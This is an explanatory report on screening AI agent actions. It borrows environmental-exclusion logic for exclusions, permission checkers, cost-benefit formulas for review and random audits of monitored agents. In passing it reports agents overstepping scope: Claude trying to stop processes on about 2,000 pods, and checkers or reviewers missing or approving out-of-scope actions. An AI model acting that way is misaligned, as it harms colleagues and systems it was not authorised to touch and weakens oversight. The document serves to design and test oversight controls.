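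The shop starts with two exclusions, one for reading logs and one for editing version-controlled settings files in the test environment. The Council on Environmental Quality says American agencies that create an exclusion should explain whether and how they will document each use of it. Documenting each use is easy for the shop, because software can record which exclusion let each action through. The record also gives auditors a list to sample from.

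An exclusion doesn't apply if the action affects a live or shared system, changes something that belongs to someone else, sends information outside the company or can't be undone. It also doesn't apply if the agent has never taken that kind of action. Where possible, software should look up these facts instead of relying on the agent to report them.

IMDA describes a similar safeguard in Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy. If a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation and the agent later adds a second command that writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

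A cap should limit how many things an agent's actions affect, not how many actions it takes. Anthropic reports that in one long internal session, Claude tried to stop processes on roughly 2,000 pods, which are small units of running software. Its permission checker flagged the commands before they ran. A cap on the number of commands might not have helped, since a single command can affect many pods.

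The checker blocks any action that breaks a stated limit, even if the damage looks small. Without this rule, a checker may approve a clear breach because the risk is low, as the Codex reviewer did in tests by Yang and colleagues. If the scope doesn't make clear whether an action is allowed, the checker sends a person a specific question and holds the action until someone answers.

### Running the five actions

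| Proposed action | What matters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the tracking service's log | Excluded category, nothing unusual | Runs without review |
| Edit a settings file | Excluded category, and version control keeps the old copy | Runs without review |
| Restart the service | In scope, but another team is using it | The checker asks that team |
| Delete old test data | The data belongs to a colleague | Blocked |
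| Email a customer about a late order | Leaves the company, and nobody can unsend it | A person reads the draft |

The file edit would get more review if the file controlled a live system.

The restart is harder to classify. The user has authorised it, and the service should be back within a minute, but the other team could lose a test that has been running all day. The user may not know about that test. The checker should ask the other team, "Can we restart the tracking service now, or should we wait until your test finishes?"

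The checker blocks the deletion without asking a person to decide, because the scope covers only the user's own files, and it gives that reason. The agent can then delete the user's files or ask the colleague about the others. The user's approval wouldn't be enough, because the other files aren't the user's to delete.

A person reviews the email because the agent wrote it for this one customer. Order confirmations can't be unsent either, but the shop may send thousands a day. It could create a narrow exclusion for messages that use a fixed template, go to the address on the order and are sent only once per order.

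### When review is worth its cost

Review pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *b*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *d* is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, and *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead. The review itself costs *c*, the reviewer wrongly blocks a share *f* of acceptable actions, and each wrong block costs *b*. The left side is the average loss the review prevents, and the right side is the review's average cost.

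If we ignore safe actions that are wrongly blocked, a review is worth doing when the expected loss, *p* × *L*, is greater than *c* / *d*, the cost of the review divided by the share of dangerous actions it catches. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, is worth using only if the expected loss is more than 7.4 times the cost of the review. For a checker that catches 89%, the expected loss must be more than 1.1 times the cost.

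The checker is also much cheaper. If a person's review costs the shop $2 and an automated check costs 2 cents, the expected loss has to exceed about $14.70 to justify the review but only a little over 2 cents to justify the check.

For the customer email, suppose that one in 200 would do harm, at an average loss of $1,000. A person's review costs $2, and the reviewer wrongly stops 5% of good emails, at $10 each, so the total cost is about $2.50 per email. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of harmful emails prevents an average loss of $4 per email, which justifies the cost. One who catches 13.6% prevents only 68 cents. Reviewers have to catch about half of the harmful emails to break even, so the shop needs to know what share its reviewers catch before it decides to use them.

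How much a wrong block disrupts work depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, it usually leads to one retry, according to Anthropic. The disruption is much greater if the agent stops overnight and waits for someone to arrive at work.

The losses are harder to estimate, but rough bands may be enough. When Anthropic graded harm in real sessions, it gave 0 to overwriting a scratch file, 7 to deleting rows from a live database and 10 to irreversible harm across a whole company. An organization could assign a rough sum of money to each band.

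The formula works best for losses the company could absorb many times. It gives the same expected loss for a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million as for a certain loss of $100, though the larger loss might put the company out of business. For actions that could do that much damage, a fixed ban or a sandbox is safer than a calculation based on a guess at *p*.

### Ten thousand actions through a two-stage checker

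Suppose the agent sends 10,000 actions to a checker with a fast filter and a slower second stage, and 50 of them are harmful. With the error rates Anthropic published in March, the results would be roughly:

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the checker | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the fast filter | 47 | 846 | 893 |
| Blocked after the slower check | 41 | 40 | 81 |
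| Allowed in the end | 8 or 9 | 9,910 | 9,919 |

The slower checker has to examine only the 893 actions the filter flags. About one in 19 of these is harmful, compared with about half of the actions the checker blocks.

These figures combine false-alarm rates from ordinary actions with miss rates from a separate dataset of 52 overeager actions. No one has measured both rates on a single set of real actions like the shop's. The figure of 50 harmful actions is an assumption. If there were only five, the checker would catch about four and still block 40 acceptable actions, so about 9% of its blocks would be correct.

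The result also depends heavily on whether the scope is clear. When Yang and colleagues replayed vague requests, Claude Code's checker missed 67% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 42% of authorised ones. At those rates, it would stop only 16 or 17 of the 50 harmful actions and block about 4,200 acceptable ones. Their figures imply that with the scope stated, it would stop 46 harmful actions and block about 200 acceptable ones. Their tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so stating the scope would probably help the shop less.

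An inattentive person asked to confirm each of the 81 blocks could undo most of the checker's work. If they refused only 13.6% of the 41 harmful actions, five or six would stay blocked. People might do better than this when half of the requests they see are harmful. Even so, the rule should send a person only the cases that need a fact or a decision from them, and leave the other blocks in place.

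Having a person review the actions that the checker allowed is also rarely worthwhile. About one in 1,170 of them would be harmful. The person's catch rate should be measured on the harmful actions that the checker missed, since these may be harder to catch. Anthropic's testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that its checker let through, or about 5%. At that catch rate and $2 a review, checking every allowed action would pay only if the average harmful one cost more than about $45,000.

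### How much evidence an exclusion needs

The same formula shows when a category can safely skip the checker. Rearranged, it gives the chance of harm at which a check just pays for itself:

break-even *p* = (*c* + *f* × *b*) / (*d* × *L* + *f* × *b*)

Suppose the check costs 2 cents, catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable ones, at $5 each. If people have followed up *n* past actions and found no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. The number of clean cases needed is therefore about three divided by the break-even chance:

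| Category | Loss from a harmful case | Break-even chance of harm | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log | $10 | 1 in 210 | 600 |
| Edit a test settings file | $50 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Restart a shared service | $5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 310,000 |

A busy company could collect 3,100 file edits fairly quickly. It would probably never collect 310,000 comparable restarts, so it should keep checking restarts. It may not need 600 cases of log reading if the tool can only read.

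A case can count as clean only if someone checked what happened afterwards. A record of approvals alone shows what reviewers expected, much like the forecasts that American agencies rely on for their exclusions. Even 3,100 approvals would establish nothing about the risk if the reviewer was inattentive.

### Auditing what skipped review

Exclusions need continued checking because the agent, its tools and its tasks change. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) expresses the error that remains as *e* × (1 − *H*), where *e* is 1 when a decision is wrong and *H* is 1 when someone audits it. The company learns *e* only when *H* is 1, so it doesn't see the errors that get through.

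*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Reading flagged transcripts is a sensible way to look for serious incidents, but it doesn't show how many incidents the monitors missed. To estimate that, people would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

The shop can audit the riskier category more heavily, as long as it chooses actions at random within each category. Suppose that in one week 8,000 log reads and 1,000 file edits skip review. Auditors examine 80 of the reads and 300 of the edits, and find no harmful reads and three harmful edits. Each audited edit represents about 3.3 edits, so about ten of the week's edits were probably harmful, or about 1% of them.

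That is ten times the break-even chance for edits. Even the low end of the plausible range, about 0.2%, is above the break-even chance. The shop should therefore send edits back to the checker while it looks for a pattern. If all three harmful edits changed files that took effect immediately, the shop could restore the exclusion only for edits to other files.

The 80 reads are much weaker evidence. The review found no harm in them, but the true rate of harm could still be almost 4%, so the shop would need several more weeks of samples to confirm that the rate for log reads stays below their break-even chance.

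Auditors should wait long enough for harm to appear, since a colleague may not notice a deleted setting for several days. They should also sample both the actions that the checker approved and those it blocked, so that the shop learns how often its checker is wrong as well as how well its exclusions work.

### What governments and researchers recommend

Singapore's guidance is consistent with much of this rule. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, for example on the size of a purchase. IMDA suggests blocking an action by default if it is a new kind that no approval policy covers, or if the people who approve actions can't be reached.

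Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. If a company applied this list literally, a person would have to review every order confirmation, so the company still needs a way to exclude routine cases.

IMDA also describes CodeBuddy's approval rules. Reading files needs no approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or a particular command. Shell commands can therefore get longer-lasting permission than file edits, even though they are often more dangerous. CodeBuddy's monitoring for suspicious commands should reduce the risk.

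Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an agent addendum to the government's technical standard for AI on 4 June. Government agencies must identify effective human oversight, which can include human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions, and must assign a person to be accountable for what AI agents do. The Digital Transformation Agency's design guidance adds that agents should have access only to the tools they need and should not be able to bypass approvals to finish a task.

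The Australian standard is clear about who is responsible, but it sets no acceptable miss rate and no limit on how many actions one person can review. Two government agencies could both follow it and have reviewers with very different workloads and miss rates.

Reid and colleagues fill part of this gap. They recommend limiting how many reviews each person does in a given period, with a separate limit for each level of risk. If agents produce more requests than the limits allow, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This is an advantage over project screening, because an environmental authority usually can't tell developers to submit fewer applications.

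They also recommend adding known errors to the approval queue to test whether reviewers notice them. This tests reviewers better than the two measures IMDA suggests (how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond) because the company knows the right answer to each planted case. If the shop plants 40 harmful drafts over a few months and its reviewers catch 20, their true catch rate is probably between 35% and 65%. That range includes the 50% needed to justify reviewing emails, so the shop would need a larger test to be sure.

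Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) propose scoring risks instead. Their *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve features, including how widely it could do damage and whether its actions are reversible. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, so low scores on other features can't hide a serious risk. If the scores were averaged, an agent with eleven 1s and one 3 would get only 1.17.

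The drawback is that many useful agents will have at least one 3. The shop's agent would be in the top tier because it can send emails, which can't be unsent. That is a good reason for strong controls on the agent as a whole, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular log read needs review. Liu and colleagues demonstrate the method with an example, which can't show how often the method chooses the wrong tier.

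*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a simpler design that works on single actions. Fixed rules block some actions and allow others, based on whether the action can be undone and how much damage it could do, and a person decides the rest. The shop's rule adds a checker before the person, because the remaining actions could number in the thousands each day. It also requires a check for unusual circumstances before an excluded action runs.

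### Where the comparison with projects fails

Environmental screeners can spend weeks on a decision and consult other authorities. A checker that takes even a minute per action would make most agents too slow to be useful. Some actions can wait, though. The shop could hold the customer email for an hour with little harm, which would give a person time to read it properly.

Complaints and lawsuits have exposed some of the worst mistakes in project screening, but agent actions have no public comment period, and the people they affect usually can't challenge a decision before it takes effect. A colleague whose data an agent proposes to delete may not even know that a review took place. Asking the owner before deleting anything is the nearest practical equivalent to consultation. Using auditors who don't run the agent would also help, since a court is unlikely to examine the company's log.

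Many agent actions are easier to reverse than a dam or a mine, so a company can sometimes run an action first and review the result, whereas an environmental assessment has to rely on predictions. Wu and colleagues' system runs the action in an isolated copy of the workspace. On a second benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of runs with their system, compared with 14.8–21.2% for the existing systems they tested. Giving the reviewer predicted effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while giving observed effects reduced both. The shop could test its file edit this way, but not the email, because its effects depend on the customer who receives it.

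Another advantage is that the shop can replay recorded actions, as Yang and colleagues did to compare checkers on the same set. Before changing a rule, it could count how many past harmful actions a new exclusion would have let through. A regulator can apply a new threshold to old applications, but it rarely knows which of those projects did damage. The shop would still need people to label the recorded actions correctly. Replay also can't show what the agent would have done next if the checker had given a different answer.

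Finally, conventional risk assessment calls for a list of everything a system will do, and nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues suggest two alternatives: approve the agent's plans instead of the agent, or build up evidence over time, as an employer does with an apprentice. The second is close to how exclusions grow under the shop's rule. But they point out that an AI, unlike an apprentice, can't be held answerable for a mistake. A developer who breaks a permit can be fined, but any penalty for an agent's mistakes has to fall on the company or the people who run it.
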